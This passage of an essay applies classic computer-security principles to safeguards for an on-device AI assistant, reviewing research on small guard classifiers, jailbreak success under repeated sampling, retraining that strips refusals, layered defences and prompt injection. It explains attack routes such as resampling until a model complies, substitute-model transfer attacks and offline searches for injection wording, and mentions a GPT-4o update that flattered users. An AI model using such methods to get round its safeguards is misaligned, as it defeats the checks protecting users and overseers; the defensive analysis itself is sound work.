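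Rules that are easy to read can still make a safeguard less accurate. Putting a pattern filter in front of the decision-tree classifier lowered its F1 on familiar prompts from 0.968 to 0.909, probably because the patterns blocked harmless text. Because the patterns are readable, though, a developer can find the one responsible and delete it.

### Smaller guards trained by larger ones

Another way to get a cheap guard is distillation, which trains a small model to copy the judgements of a large one. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, had the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 sort about 97,000 prompts into seven kinds of harm or none. They then trained six smaller classifiers on the results and tested them on prompts that other people had labelled. The scores below are averages of the F1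 for each kind of harm:

| Guard | Ordinary harmful prompts | Adversarially worded prompts | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 0.545 | 0.598 | 11.5% |
| Distilled language model, 0.5 billion | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% |
| Distilled DistilBERT, 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% |
| Word counts | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% |

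The researchers used word counts as a minimum standard and wrote that a learned model that couldn't beat them had "not earned its complexity". None of the distilled networks beat word counts on the ordinary harmful prompts. But word counts blocked a quarter of the harmless prompts, many of which the researchers had chosen because they looked suspicious. The 0.5-billion-parameter model blocked fewer than 4% of them, so its complexity has a benefit that a phone's owner would notice.

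Most of the differences in F1 are within the margin of error. Guards of every size did poorly on harmful advice and non-violent crime, which da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute to how those categories are defined. If they are right, a larger guard would not help much. In a simpler test of whether the guards blocked harmful prompts at all, the 8-billion-parameter teacher missed 26% and the 0.5-billion-parameter student missed 29%. These tests did not measure jailbreak detection, which the researchers left to separate models.

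The distilled model can run without a graphics processor. With 8-bit weights, it took about 128 milliseconds per prompt on a six-core desktop processor. Mamba, with about a quarter as many parameters, took almost 1.7 seconds on Majhi and colleagues' 32-core server. Different software and hardware account for some of this gap, but a developer can't infer how fast a model will run from its number of parameters.

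### Whether larger guards judge better

Guards with 4 billion parameters or fewer may struggle with ambiguous or reworded requests, since judging these depends most on understanding the text. Some evidence supports this. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that small models could reject attacks about as well as a larger one but wrongly blocked many more legitimate requests. The larger model, a version of Qwen3, runs quickly because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, but most phones can't store all 30 billion.

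*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) changed the wording of the instructions given to each guard. The accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma varied by 20.7 percentage points across seven wordings, while that of two 8-billion-parameter guards varied by about one point.

The same study gives a reason to distrust large guards. Qwen3Guard, one of those two, classified 91% of prompts from public test sets correctly but only 34% of 145 new prompts, which is worse than guessing. The accuracy of a 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian fell by only 6.3 points. Qwen3Guard's training data may have closely resembled the public tests. A reviewer who relied on those tests would have chosen the wrong guard.

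Size makes little difference in several other comparisons:

- Wang and Li give average F1 scores on English prompts of 82.4, 83.3 and 83.9 for Qwen3Guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.
- In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scores 0.73 on one set of prompts and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 scores 0.71.
- *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter guard that scores 88.2 when the rules change from one request to the next, against 88.8 for a general model with 26 billion parameters.

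Much of this evidence comes from public test sets, so it may overstate how well the small guards handle new wording. They may also be less accurate at judging a model's answers than at judging prompts. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports that its compact classifiers come within 1.3 points of the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard on prompts, but that larger models still lead on answers and on languages other than English. A phone assistant for a multilingual household might therefore need a larger guard than an assistant whose guard only checks English prompts.

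Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which makes them more complex. According to *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), a 395-million-parameter classifier that gives only a verdict can match a reasoning guard that is about 100 times slower. *AdaGuard* found that reasoning improved its verdicts overall, perhaps because a guard has more to work out when the rules keep changing. A phone maker with a fixed set of rules has less reason to use a reasoning guard.

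Papernot found a similar pattern in earlier research on image classifiers. Adversarial training, which adds attack examples to the training data, could outperform many elaborate defences against slightly altered images if done carefully. These results are a good reason to try the simple method first, but they concern accuracy. A network trained by a simple method is no easier to interpret.

### Other ways to inspect a guard

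Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a trained network, might eventually make the missing inspection possible. Papernot describes a method that finds the training examples whose internal representations are closest to those of a new input. This method could show a reviewer that a guard had allowed a request for explosives because the request resembled harmless chemistry questions in the guard's training data. The developer could then improve the training examples.

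But such an explanation covers only one verdict at a time, for an input someone has already thought to try. To replace reading the code, an explanation would have to cover everything that could make the guard pass a request, including inputs nobody has tried.

Formal verification proves that a program has some property for every input of a given kind, including untested inputs. It needs an exact statement of that property, which nobody has for "blocks harmful requests". It can prove narrower claims, some of which are easier to establish outside the guard. For example, a developer may want to be sure that invisible characters can never change the guard's verdict. Proving this about a network with a billion parameters would be very difficult, but if a few lines of ordinary code remove all such characters before the guard reads the text, a reviewer can confirm it in minutes.

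The developer of the phone assistant can apply economy of mechanism in the same way to the code that surrounds the guard. This code has to send every answer to the guard, hold the answer back until the verdict arrives, and discard it if the verdict is "unsafe". It can be short enough to read line by line even if the guard is not.

The connection between the two should be simple as well. When Papernot and others built CleverHans, a software library for testing attacks on models, they found that programmers often made mistakes unless the library gave them a clear and simple way to get a model's predictions. A guard that can return only "safe" or "unsafe" leaves little room for such mistakes. A reviewer can also establish that the worst such a guard can do is give a wrong verdict, though only testing can suggest how often it will do so.

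## Open design and work factor on a device the attacker owns

Under the principle of open design, protection should depend on a key, not on attackers' ignorance. A developer would violate this principle by keeping a guard secret to hide its mistakes from attackers. The developer may do so if reviewers cannot find those mistakes by reading the guard's weights, hoping that attackers cannot find them either but wanting to make sure.

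Saltzer and Schroeder describe password files that meet this standard. Some systems stored only the result of putting each password through a transformation that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even if the transformation was public, a thief who copied the file would struggle to recover a password. The password served as a key, a small secret that was easy to guard and that its owner could replace after a leak without any change to the software.

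### Looking for the key

A key gives authorized users access, but the developer's rule against bomb-making instructions applies to every user, so none of them needs a key. Anything the developer hides can only keep attackers ignorant. That might still slow them down, depending on how long each secret stays hidden on a phone.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt-level defence. A software wrapper removes web addresses and known jailbreak phrases from the user's text, replaces some words with synonyms, and scores the result by its similarity to known unsafe prompts. This risk score determines which system prompt the model receives, from mild guidance to strict refusal. The researchers published their code, but an app that used it could keep its own phrases, score limits and system prompts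 secret.

The system prompt makes a poor key. The app has to store it on the phone and put it into the model's input, so an owner with some skill can find it. Attackers often don't need it anyway, since many jailbreaks work for people who have never seen it.

An owner can discover the phrases and score limits by trial, because every blocked request reveals something about the rule that blocked it. Papernot describes a systematic version of this for models whose internals are hidden. The attacker sends chosen inputs, trains a substitute model on the answers, and looks for attacks on the substitute. These attacks often work on the original too, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

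Papernot expected hidden model weights to become known when an insider leaks them or someone recovers them from a device that runs the model. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that it is "simply not realistic" to keep a widely distributed system secret. This applies to a phone maker that installs the same model on millions of phones. The phone maker also cannot replace leaked weights the way a user replaces a password, because new weights require another round of training and every old copy keeps working.

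The wrapper's random choice of synonyms is the one part of it that nobody can know in advance. In this it resembles the one-time passwords of 1975. But an attacker can keep submitting the same text until the choice happens to suit the attack, so the randomness only delays attackers.

Cryptography could supply a real key. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, discuss three ways to distribute a model without giving its users full control:

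- Hardware locking ties the model to particular secure chips. This needs specialised hardware, and the paper expects it to help only in niche applications.
- Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, would let a developer release an encrypted model and keep the sole ability to encrypt inputs for it. Current systems can handle only tens of millions of parameters, about a hundredth of what the phone assistant has.
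- Split deployment keeps part of the model on a server. Attackers can try to reconstruct the missing part, and the phone has to contact the server repeatedly as the model writes.

The last two would also end offline use, which is a main reason for having a model on the phone.

The owner's fingerprint already serves as a key for actions on the phone. If the surrounding system requires it before the assistant messages an unknown number, the rule can be public, because a stranger who has read the rule still can't provide the fingerprint. Open design applies here as it did in 1975, and outside reviewers can study the code without weakening it.

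Publishing a guard model's weights for review helps attackers, because the guard has no separate secret key to protect it once they know how it works. But a developer whose guard runs on a phone loses less by publishing than a company that hosts its guard, since a determined attacker can get the weights from the phone anyway. Secrecy keeps out reviewers who respect the licence for longer than it keeps out such attackers. Simon, for example, respected the licence and studied Apple's model only from the outside.

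### How long safeguards last in downloadable models

Someone who has a model's weights can search offline for inputs that make it fail, run it without its external checks, or retrain it until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues say external filters are trivial to disable in this situation, so research on durable safeguards concentrates on retraining attacks.

They report that ordinary refusal training gives way within dozens of training steps. Developers of more resistant methods often claim to withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers test these methods, the best last for several hundred steps. (A step usually processes several examples at once, so the two figures are closer than they look.)

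*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 downloadable models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of retraining. For each model and each kind of tampering, a program searched for the most damaging settings. The researchers counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, since a model that has lost its abilities is little use to an attacker. They rated the tampered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly it complied. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

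Some of the 21 models had little protection even before anyone tampered with them. One Mistral model already scored 0.64 for harmfulness. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 is a better test because Meta had trained it substantially for safety, and tampering raised its score to 0.88. A version that other researchers had hardened against tampering reached 0.76, but the hardening had already cut its knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18. Retraining on harmless data also raised the harmfulness scores, so an app developer who adapts a model to a new task can accidentally weaken its refusals.

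Filtering the training data gives longer-lasting protection, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they retrained their filtered models. Even so, Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of retraining steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They do not know whether finding suitable training text is a serious obstacle. Enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so they think developers can only hope to make retraining difficult enough.

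That is a work factor, and it falls sharply after the first attacker. People have already published thousands of text models retrained to remove their safeguards, so the next attacker only has to download one. Once defeating the phone assistant's refusals takes more effort than downloading an unrestricted model, strengthening them further does nothing to stop a determined owner. A stranger who wants the owner's contact list cannot use a downloaded model instead, because the stranger has to mislead the model on that phone.

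### Counting attempts

Saltzer and Schroeder could seldom calculate a work factor, because repetition does not defeat most of the mechanisms they described. A person who is not on a file's access list gets the same refusal on the millionth request as on the first. But the software that runs a language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the model may refuse a request once and answer it when it is repeated.

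If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 1%, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 63% after 100. If the phone takes ten seconds per answer, 100 attempts take less than 17 minutes, and a script can run them unattended.

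There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, so 100 guesses have only a 0.02% chance of finding one chosen at random, and finding it takes about 228,000 guesses on average. Jailbreaking a model would take as much effort only if its refusals failed just once in 228,000 attempts. Even in 1975, that was a weak standard against an attacker with a fast computer. A jailbreak may also work for everyone who has the same model, while a stolen password opens only one account.

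Repeating a harmful request can get an answer from a small model when asking once does not. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 through Ollama, a program for running models locally, at its default level of randomness. When they sent each request once, none of their three judging methods counted any answer as a success. When they sent each request 100 times without changing a word, a judge based on a larger language model found a harmful answer to half of the requests.

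If the 50 requests had all been equally hard, that result would imply a p of about 0.7%. A test that made each request once would then have found no failures about 71% of the time.

A cruder judge, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, gave 100%. This figure is too high because some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Nguyen and colleagues warn that choosing among many answers also magnifies a judge's errors, which follow the same formula. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, then after 100 answers per request it will have flagged at least one answer for 63% of the requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

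### Attempts that are not alike

The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt and that the attempts are independent. At the extreme, if a developer turns off random sampling, 100 identical requests normally all get the same answer, so they give the attacker no better chance of success than one request.

Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model answers half of all harmful requests 2% of the time and the other half never. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but repetition helps less:

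| Attempts | All requests at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0% | Four-letter password |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.0002% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 0.002% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% | 0.2% |

Passwords have the opposite weakness, because people choose some of them far more often than others. Saltzer and Schroeder cite a study of about 300 self-chosen passwords in which more than half were very short or closely connected with their owners. Calculating the odds of a correct guess from the number of possible passwords made these look much safer than they were.

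Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single p with a spread of probabilities, described by two numbers, α and β, which they estimate from a modest number of attempts on each request. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that succeed at least once is then approximately

1 − C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

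and Γ is a function that extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many requests almost never succeed, so the total climbs slowly. In one of their simulations, α is 0.4 and β is 4, which makes the average chance per attempt about 9%. The simple formula would predict that virtually every request succeeds within 100 attempts. This one gives about 74% after 100 and 89% after 1,000.

Using 100 attempts per request, their best method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler baseline. Success rates also rise with repeated attempts at different speeds for different attacks. Against one OpenAI model, an attack that was less successful than another on the first attempt was more successful by the fifteenth. A developer who compares defences using single attempts may therefore prepare for the wrong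 attack.

These calculations assume an attacker who repeats one method, but one who learns from each refusal would succeed sooner. If learning raised the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point per attempt, starting from 1%, the attacker would have even odds after 29 attempts instead of 69. Someone may also find a new method with a much higher p, and nobody can say how long that will take. Saltzer and Schroeder had the same problem with programming errors. Work factor still fits learned safeguards better than it fitted most mechanisms of that time, because a developer can at least measure how much work the known attacks take. That measurement gives an upper limit on the work an attacker has to do, and a cleverer attacker may need far less.

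### Tests by attackers who know the defence

Papernot observes that an attacker usually has much less work if the defender must commit to a design first. A phone maker always commits first, because the model is on the phone before the attacker starts.

Adaptive tests reveal this advantage, which fixed lists of old jailbreaks miss. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that attackers of language models always appear to succeed without substantially more effort. If so, the defences have hardly raised the work factor, even if they performed well on a fixed test.

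Whether a defence works can depend on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a deliberately weakened form of retraining. One of them, Booster, reduced the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the attack brought the score of every model they had defended in this way to at least 0.82. Booster might therefore help against careless or casual retraining, but it is not reliable against a determined attacker.

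Open design suggests giving the phone assistant's testers the system prompt, the filter's rules and the 4-bit weights. The developer should let them revise their attacks after each failure, and should record how many attempts and hours they needed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting cumulative failures over repeated attempts, with the same number of responses allowed for each method. In their tests, one attack led another by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed how many responses and searches each attack could use.

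### A service that can watch its users

A company that hosts a model can make repeated attempts harder. Suppose it closes an account after 20 blocked attempts. If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of succeeding, an attacker has an 18% chance of success per account and has to keep opening new ones. The company can also study the blocked requests and improve its filters for every user at once.

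Anthropic runs its Claude models on its own servers and guards them with classifiers trained to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first generation increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. Testers in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many questions.

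*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs much less computation. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to find one strategy for getting detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. They found a single serious weakness, after 30 hours. By using it, they got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give, but no strategy did this for all eight. In a month of ordinary traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of requests.

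One discovery in 198,000 attempts is close to the average number of guesses needed to find a four-letter password. That rate is far lower than the 1% in the earlier examples, though the comparison is loose because these testers were learning as they went. The classifiers also have a narrow task, so they can combine strong protection with few false refusals more easily than a general filter for harmful requests could.

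A single discovery also gives only a weak estimate of the discovery rate. Testers of an earlier version found five weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. If the new version were no more resistant, they would still have found at most one in 198,000 attempts about half the time. None of those five worked on all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A work factor measured with one group of testers may therefore not apply to a better-equipped group.

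Running the same classifiers on a phone would not provide this protection. The owner could remove them or test attacks on them indefinitely, and by default nobody would count the attempts, review them or close an account. Google's AICore limits how many requests each app can make, but that limit no longer applies if the owner copies the weights to another machine.

Updates reach a phone less reliably too. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users and encourage self-harm, and restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, because anyone can download the weights and no one can recall the existing copies. A phone maker is somewhere in between, since it can send a new model with a system update but an attacker can keep the old one.

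Offline search also helps a stranger who attacks through messages. The stranger can try thousands of wordings on a copy of the model and send only the one that works best. The victim's phone then receives a single message, so it cannot stop the search by limiting attempts or detect it by logging failures. The victim's other messages may still spoil the attack, since the stranger cannot reproduce them exactly when testing.

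### Who can alter the record

When a safeguard fails, a record of the failure can still be useful. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a military plan. If its owners know that an enemy has seen it, they can replace it, which makes the stolen plan worthless. They also mention that some computers of their day recorded when each file was last used. This record could expose misuse if nobody could tamper with it and the file's owner saw it.

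The phone assistant can meet both conditions against prompt injection. The surrounding system can log which messages the model read, which tools it then called, and where it sent data. The attacker acts only through the model, so the log is safe as long as the model cannot write to it directly or change it through a tool.

An owner who sees that the assistant sent the contact list to a stranger at 9:14 can warn the people on it and block the sender, but can't undo the disclosure. The log should record the sender and time of each message but not its text, because storing the text would give the owner a second set of private data to protect.

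Jailbreaks are harder to record than tool calls, which are definite events. The software can't distinguish a successful jailbreak from an ordinary answer, because a guard that detected it would have blocked it. A company that hosts its models can search its old logs again when it has a better classifier. On a phone, the attacker owns the log that would incriminate them, and can delete it or run a copy of the model that keeps no log. Sending the log to the phone maker would put it out of the attacker's reach, but it would also expose the private conversations that people chose a local model to protect.

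Copying the weights leaves no visible damage, as breaking into a cabinet would. The nearest substitute for that evidence is a watermark, an unusual behaviour or pattern that the developer trains into the weights to identify copies later. Casper and colleagues prefer marks in the weights to marks added by the text-generating software, because users can switch off the software's marks. Some methods can also determine which model another was derived from using only the weights. Such evidence may help a developer trace a stolen or altered model that someone has published, but not one that stays on a private computer. The developer must also choose the watermark before the theft, and Papernot notes that removing this kind of behaviour is often easier than inserting it robustly.

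## Separation of privilege and shared safeguards

A log reveals a leak to a phone's owner only after it has happened. A second safeguard might have stopped the leak if it did not fail along with the first. Separation of privilege applies this reasoning by requiring two keys to open one lock. Saltzer and Schroeder credit R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the idea is relevant to computers, where the keys can be any two conditions that a request must meet.

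By that definition, an assistant with an input filter, a model that refuses and an output filter has three keys, because a harmful request must get past all three to succeed. But the second key is meant to prevent a single deception from opening the lock, and an attacker can defeat that purpose with one text if its wording misleads both filters and the model.

### How often two checks fail together

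Suppose checks A and B each miss 10% of attacks. The share of attacks that gets past both is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

If the errors are independent, B misses 10% of the attacks that get past A, so 1% of all attacks get past both. If B misses exactly the attacks that A misses, 10% get past both, the same as with A alone.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same quantity using ρ, the correlation between the two checks' errors. If the checks miss shares a and b of the attacks, the share that both miss is

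ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)).

If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 1% + ρ × 9%, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get through, more than five times the 1% expected if the misses were independent.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap on 560 agent actions that a good check would block. The checks were language models acting as judges, and a set of 174 text patterns written in code:

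| Pair of checks | First misses | Second misses | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge and the code patterns | 10.5% | 13.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| The same judge and a second judge | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The patterns were less accurate than the second judge but complemented the first judge much better. Of the 59 actions the first judge missed, the patterns missed only 7, while the second judge missed 29. Both judges were Anthropic models, but the misses of judges from different companies overlapped about as much.

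Making a check more accurate doesn't necessarily help it catch what another check misses. When Yang added patterns for cloud services, the pattern check's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new patterns caught nothing that any panel of three judges had missed. A developer choosing a second check should therefore test it on the first check's failures.

Nobody in Yang's experiment was trying to get past the checks. The patterns also missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection from an unfamiliar field, and Yang could not establish through formal tests that the patterns and the judges fail independently. The result supports pairing different kinds of check, but a developer can't assume that the 1.3% figure would hold against an attacker who has read the patterns.

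### Why errors coincide

Two guards may have been trained on the same public collections of jailbreaks, and so lack the same examples. A guard adapted from the same base model as the assistant may also misread the same sentences. Buying the guard from another company may not help much, since *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) reports that models from different providers make correlated errors. The paper treats it as an open question whether the layers around an agent fail independently enough to give real assurance.

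Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar training had made similar mistakes in the same difficult parts of the task. The paper also cites evidence that language models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, so better models may not solve the problem.

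Two safeguards can also depend on the same behaviour. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested a safety reminder and a defence that marks the user's text as data. Both work only if the model obeys an added instruction. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 at 4 bits, against an attacker with ten attempts, 73% of the harmful requests that got past the marking also got past the reminder. The reminder failed on 60% of all the requests, so the overlap is less striking than the 73% suggests.

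In a test with fixed prompts, marking alone let 20.3% of attacks succeed, and adding the reminder lowered this only to 18.3%. A check on the finished answer then lowered it to 9.7%. This check runs the same model again on the answer alone, so the attacker's original wording can't mislead it. It also caused a minority of the false refusals, 16 of 49 on Qwen2.5 and 4 of 64 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A phone developer who can run only one extra check should probably run it on the answer.

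The model is still judging its own output, though. With ten attempts, attackers got past all the layers on 45% of requests to Qwen2.5 and 11.7% of requests to Llama 3.1. Bayoumi and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model recognises its own harmful output.

Safeguards can fail together for reasons unrelated to the safeguards themselves. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna, an older 7-billion-parameter model, and found that attacks succeeded more often for some harmful requests than for others, even with no safeguard present. Allowing for this difference removed 71% of the correlation among the six safeguards other than the guard model. On Llama-2, which refuses more often, it removed only 34%. A high correlation between two filters is therefore weak evidence that they share a flaw, because the model may simply be very willing to answer certain requests.

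### What a stack delivers

The six safeguards other than the guard model were two filters on the wording, two classifiers that read the model's activations, a reminder, and a method that takes a majority vote over altered copies of the prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each combination directly:

| Safeguards around Vicuna | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
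| Guard model only | 3% | 26% |
| The other six | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding six safeguards to the guard model produced no measurable gain in safety and more than tripled the false refusals. This result would not have been predictable from separate tests of the safeguards, which implied that attacks would succeed 47% of the time against the six added safeguards alone and that all seven together would refuse 60% of the harmless prompts. The full stack refused 23 of 100 harmless prompts that no single safeguard had refused, apparently because the reminder and the altered copies together made the model more likely to refuse than either did alone.

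The guard model had 8 billion parameters, more than the model it guarded, and few phones could hold both. It was also less reliable than it appears in the table, since a different kind of attack got past it 19% of the time.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that attack success against a pipeline of filters rose from 0% to 71% with an attack designed for the whole pipeline.

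Stacking safeguards can still be worthwhile. Luo (2026) tested 19 attacks and 15 defences in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* and concluded that well-chosen combinations of defences provide substantial safety with little loss of usefulness. The attacks were direct and took a single turn, so the finding covers a simpler threat than someone who keeps revising their attack. The finding is compatible with Alotaibi and Ahmed's results if "well-chosen" means that each safeguard catches attacks the others miss.

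### Layers that weaken each other

Two checks no longer provide separation of privilege if the first decides whether the second runs. Bayoumi and colleagues had this problem in an early design, which used a classifier to avoid running the defences on harmless requests. Only prompts that the classifier marked as risky received further protection. It classified 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Because a prompt that got past the classifier also avoided every other defence, the researchers removed the classifier and applied the defences to every request.

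Defences can also destroy information that other defences need. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) combined 13 defences against prompt injection around Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that runs on servers. One stack of four stopped every standard attack, but the agent then completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks, compared with 32 without defences. Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between the defences.

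Another pair of defences conflicted in a banking task. One repeated the user's request after each tool result to keep the agent on course. The other removed anything that looked like a command from those results, and it deleted this trusted reminder all 13 times.

Another interaction between defences removed the separation between the agent and the defence that checks its actions. A user asked the agent to post an exact sentence in a chat channel. One defence paraphrased the request, and both the agent and the checking defence then worked from the paraphrase. The check could no longer detect that the wording was wrong because it didn't have the original request.

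The repairs were mostly simple. Chen and colleagues gave the action check the original request and cleaned only text from outside. Preserving information about each text's source raised task completion for the stack of four from 5% to 35%. The surrounding system on a phone can supply this information.

A lighter stack of two safeguards, which marked outside text and restricted the available tools, did better than the repaired one. With it, the agent completed 77.5% of harmless tasks. When Chen and colleagues tailored attacks to each complete stack, 8% succeeded against the two safeguards, the same rate as against the original four. The four-safeguard stack had looked safer in the standard test partly because it left the agent able to do very little, harmful or harmless.

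### A rule in code and a tap from the owner

The phone assistant can require two separate checks before it sends a message. A learned judge examines the proposed message, and a rule in code checks that the recipient's number matches the one in the thread the owner opened. The rule does not depend on wording, whereas Yang's patterns match the text of an action, so an attacker who knew them could choose words that avoid them all. To get the contact list, a stranger would have to mislead the judge and also either find a bug in the rule or change the number it compares against.

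The owner's confirmation is another key, so the stranger has to deceive both the model and the owner. Saltzer and Schroeder call such a step a "prescript" in their glossary. A prescript is a rule that people must follow before they gain access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement.

A stranger may still deceive both the assistant and the owner with one text. For example, a fake message from the owner's bank could lead the assistant to draft a reply containing account details and also persuade the owner to approve it. The confirmation screen should therefore show facts that the stranger did not write, such as the recipient's actual number and whether it is in the contact list. It should also show the exact text of the reply, because the model's summary may repeat the deception.

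In a jailbreak, the phone's owner would hold both keys. On a child's phone, a parent could hold the second key by keeping the passcode for an unfiltered mode, but on an adult's own phone there is usually nobody else to hold it.

### Owners who approve by habit

A person is also an imperfect check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the "human weak link" among its principles and warns that users may allow something harmful because they do not understand the prompt. Other users would understand the prompts but have stopped reading them.

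The arithmetic is the same as for two filters. Suppose the model follows 10% of hidden instructions. If the owner approves 20% of the resulting requests, 2% of the attacks succeed. If the owner always taps "yes", 10% succeed, and the confirmation step adds a delay but no protection.

Frequent approval requests encourage this habit. Kim and colleagues' labelling design produced about 1.5 warnings per task in one test. At that rate, someone who gave the assistant 30 tasks a day would see about 45 warnings, nearly all for things they had asked for. Approving would almost always be right, so reading the warnings would seem like a waste of time.

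A phone maker can show fewer warnings by exempting replies to a thread the owner has just opened, while still requiring confirmation for new recipients and private data. Each exemption needs care, since Claude Code leaked keys through a command its developers had wrongly exempted. For the riskiest actions, the phone could require the owner to pick the recipient from a list instead of tapping "yes", so that a habitual tap would not complete the action.

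Published results give little evidence of how much protection confirmation provides in practice. In Yang's experiment, one judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human. It missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if referrals count as catches, and 9.8% if they do not. Yang had no data on what a reviewer would have decided about the referred actions.

### The same model on millions of phones

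Even an attentive owner relies on the same model as millions of other people, which conflicts with least common mechanism, the principle that users should share as little machinery as possible. Running a separate copy on each phone mostly removes the danger of leaks between users, since the copies exchange nothing. But the copies have identical weights, so a mistake in the model still affects everyone.

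A model stored on a phone resembles the private libraries that Saltzer and Schroeder preferred to shared supervisor programs. But a private copy protects its user from a mistake in the model only if the user can replace it or do without it, and few phone owners can replace the model behind a built-in assistant.

An attacker can spread the work of finding a jailbreak over every phone that runs the same model. If it takes 1,000 hours to find a message that works, and a million phones receive it, that is 3.6 seconds of work per phone. An attacker with a private copy of the weights can also make repeated attempts on it, which makes the search easier.

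Using different models would limit the damage. When Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had defeated a defended Qwen2.5 and replayed each one once on Llama 3.1 behind the same defence, only 7% worked. Suppose a phone maker divided its phones equally among ten models, and an attack always worked on the model it was written for and on 7% of phones with any other. It would then succeed on

1/10 + 9/10 × 7% ≈ 16%

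of the phones, instead of all of them. The real benefit is uncertain. The 7% comes from a single pair of models, and because the models choose words partly at random, some of the attacks might also have failed if replayed on Qwen2.5.

Ten models would also cost far more to train, test and repair, and an attacker could still send ten messages, one written for each model. Varying or adding protections outside the weights is cheaper. An attack that misleads every copy of the model still has to get past each app's rules about recipients and data, and past each owner.

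### Using a shared weakness as an alarm

If one jailbreak works on many models, a defender can test it on a small model first. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) produced about 30,000 jailbreak prompts for three large models, then gave them to six small models with between 125 million and 1 billion parameters. Many of the prompts drew at least some harmful answers from the small models, whereas ordinary prompts almost never did.

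Their safeguard uses this difference before the large model sees a prompt:

1. A small model writes 20 draft answers.
2. A guard model judges each draft together with the prompt.
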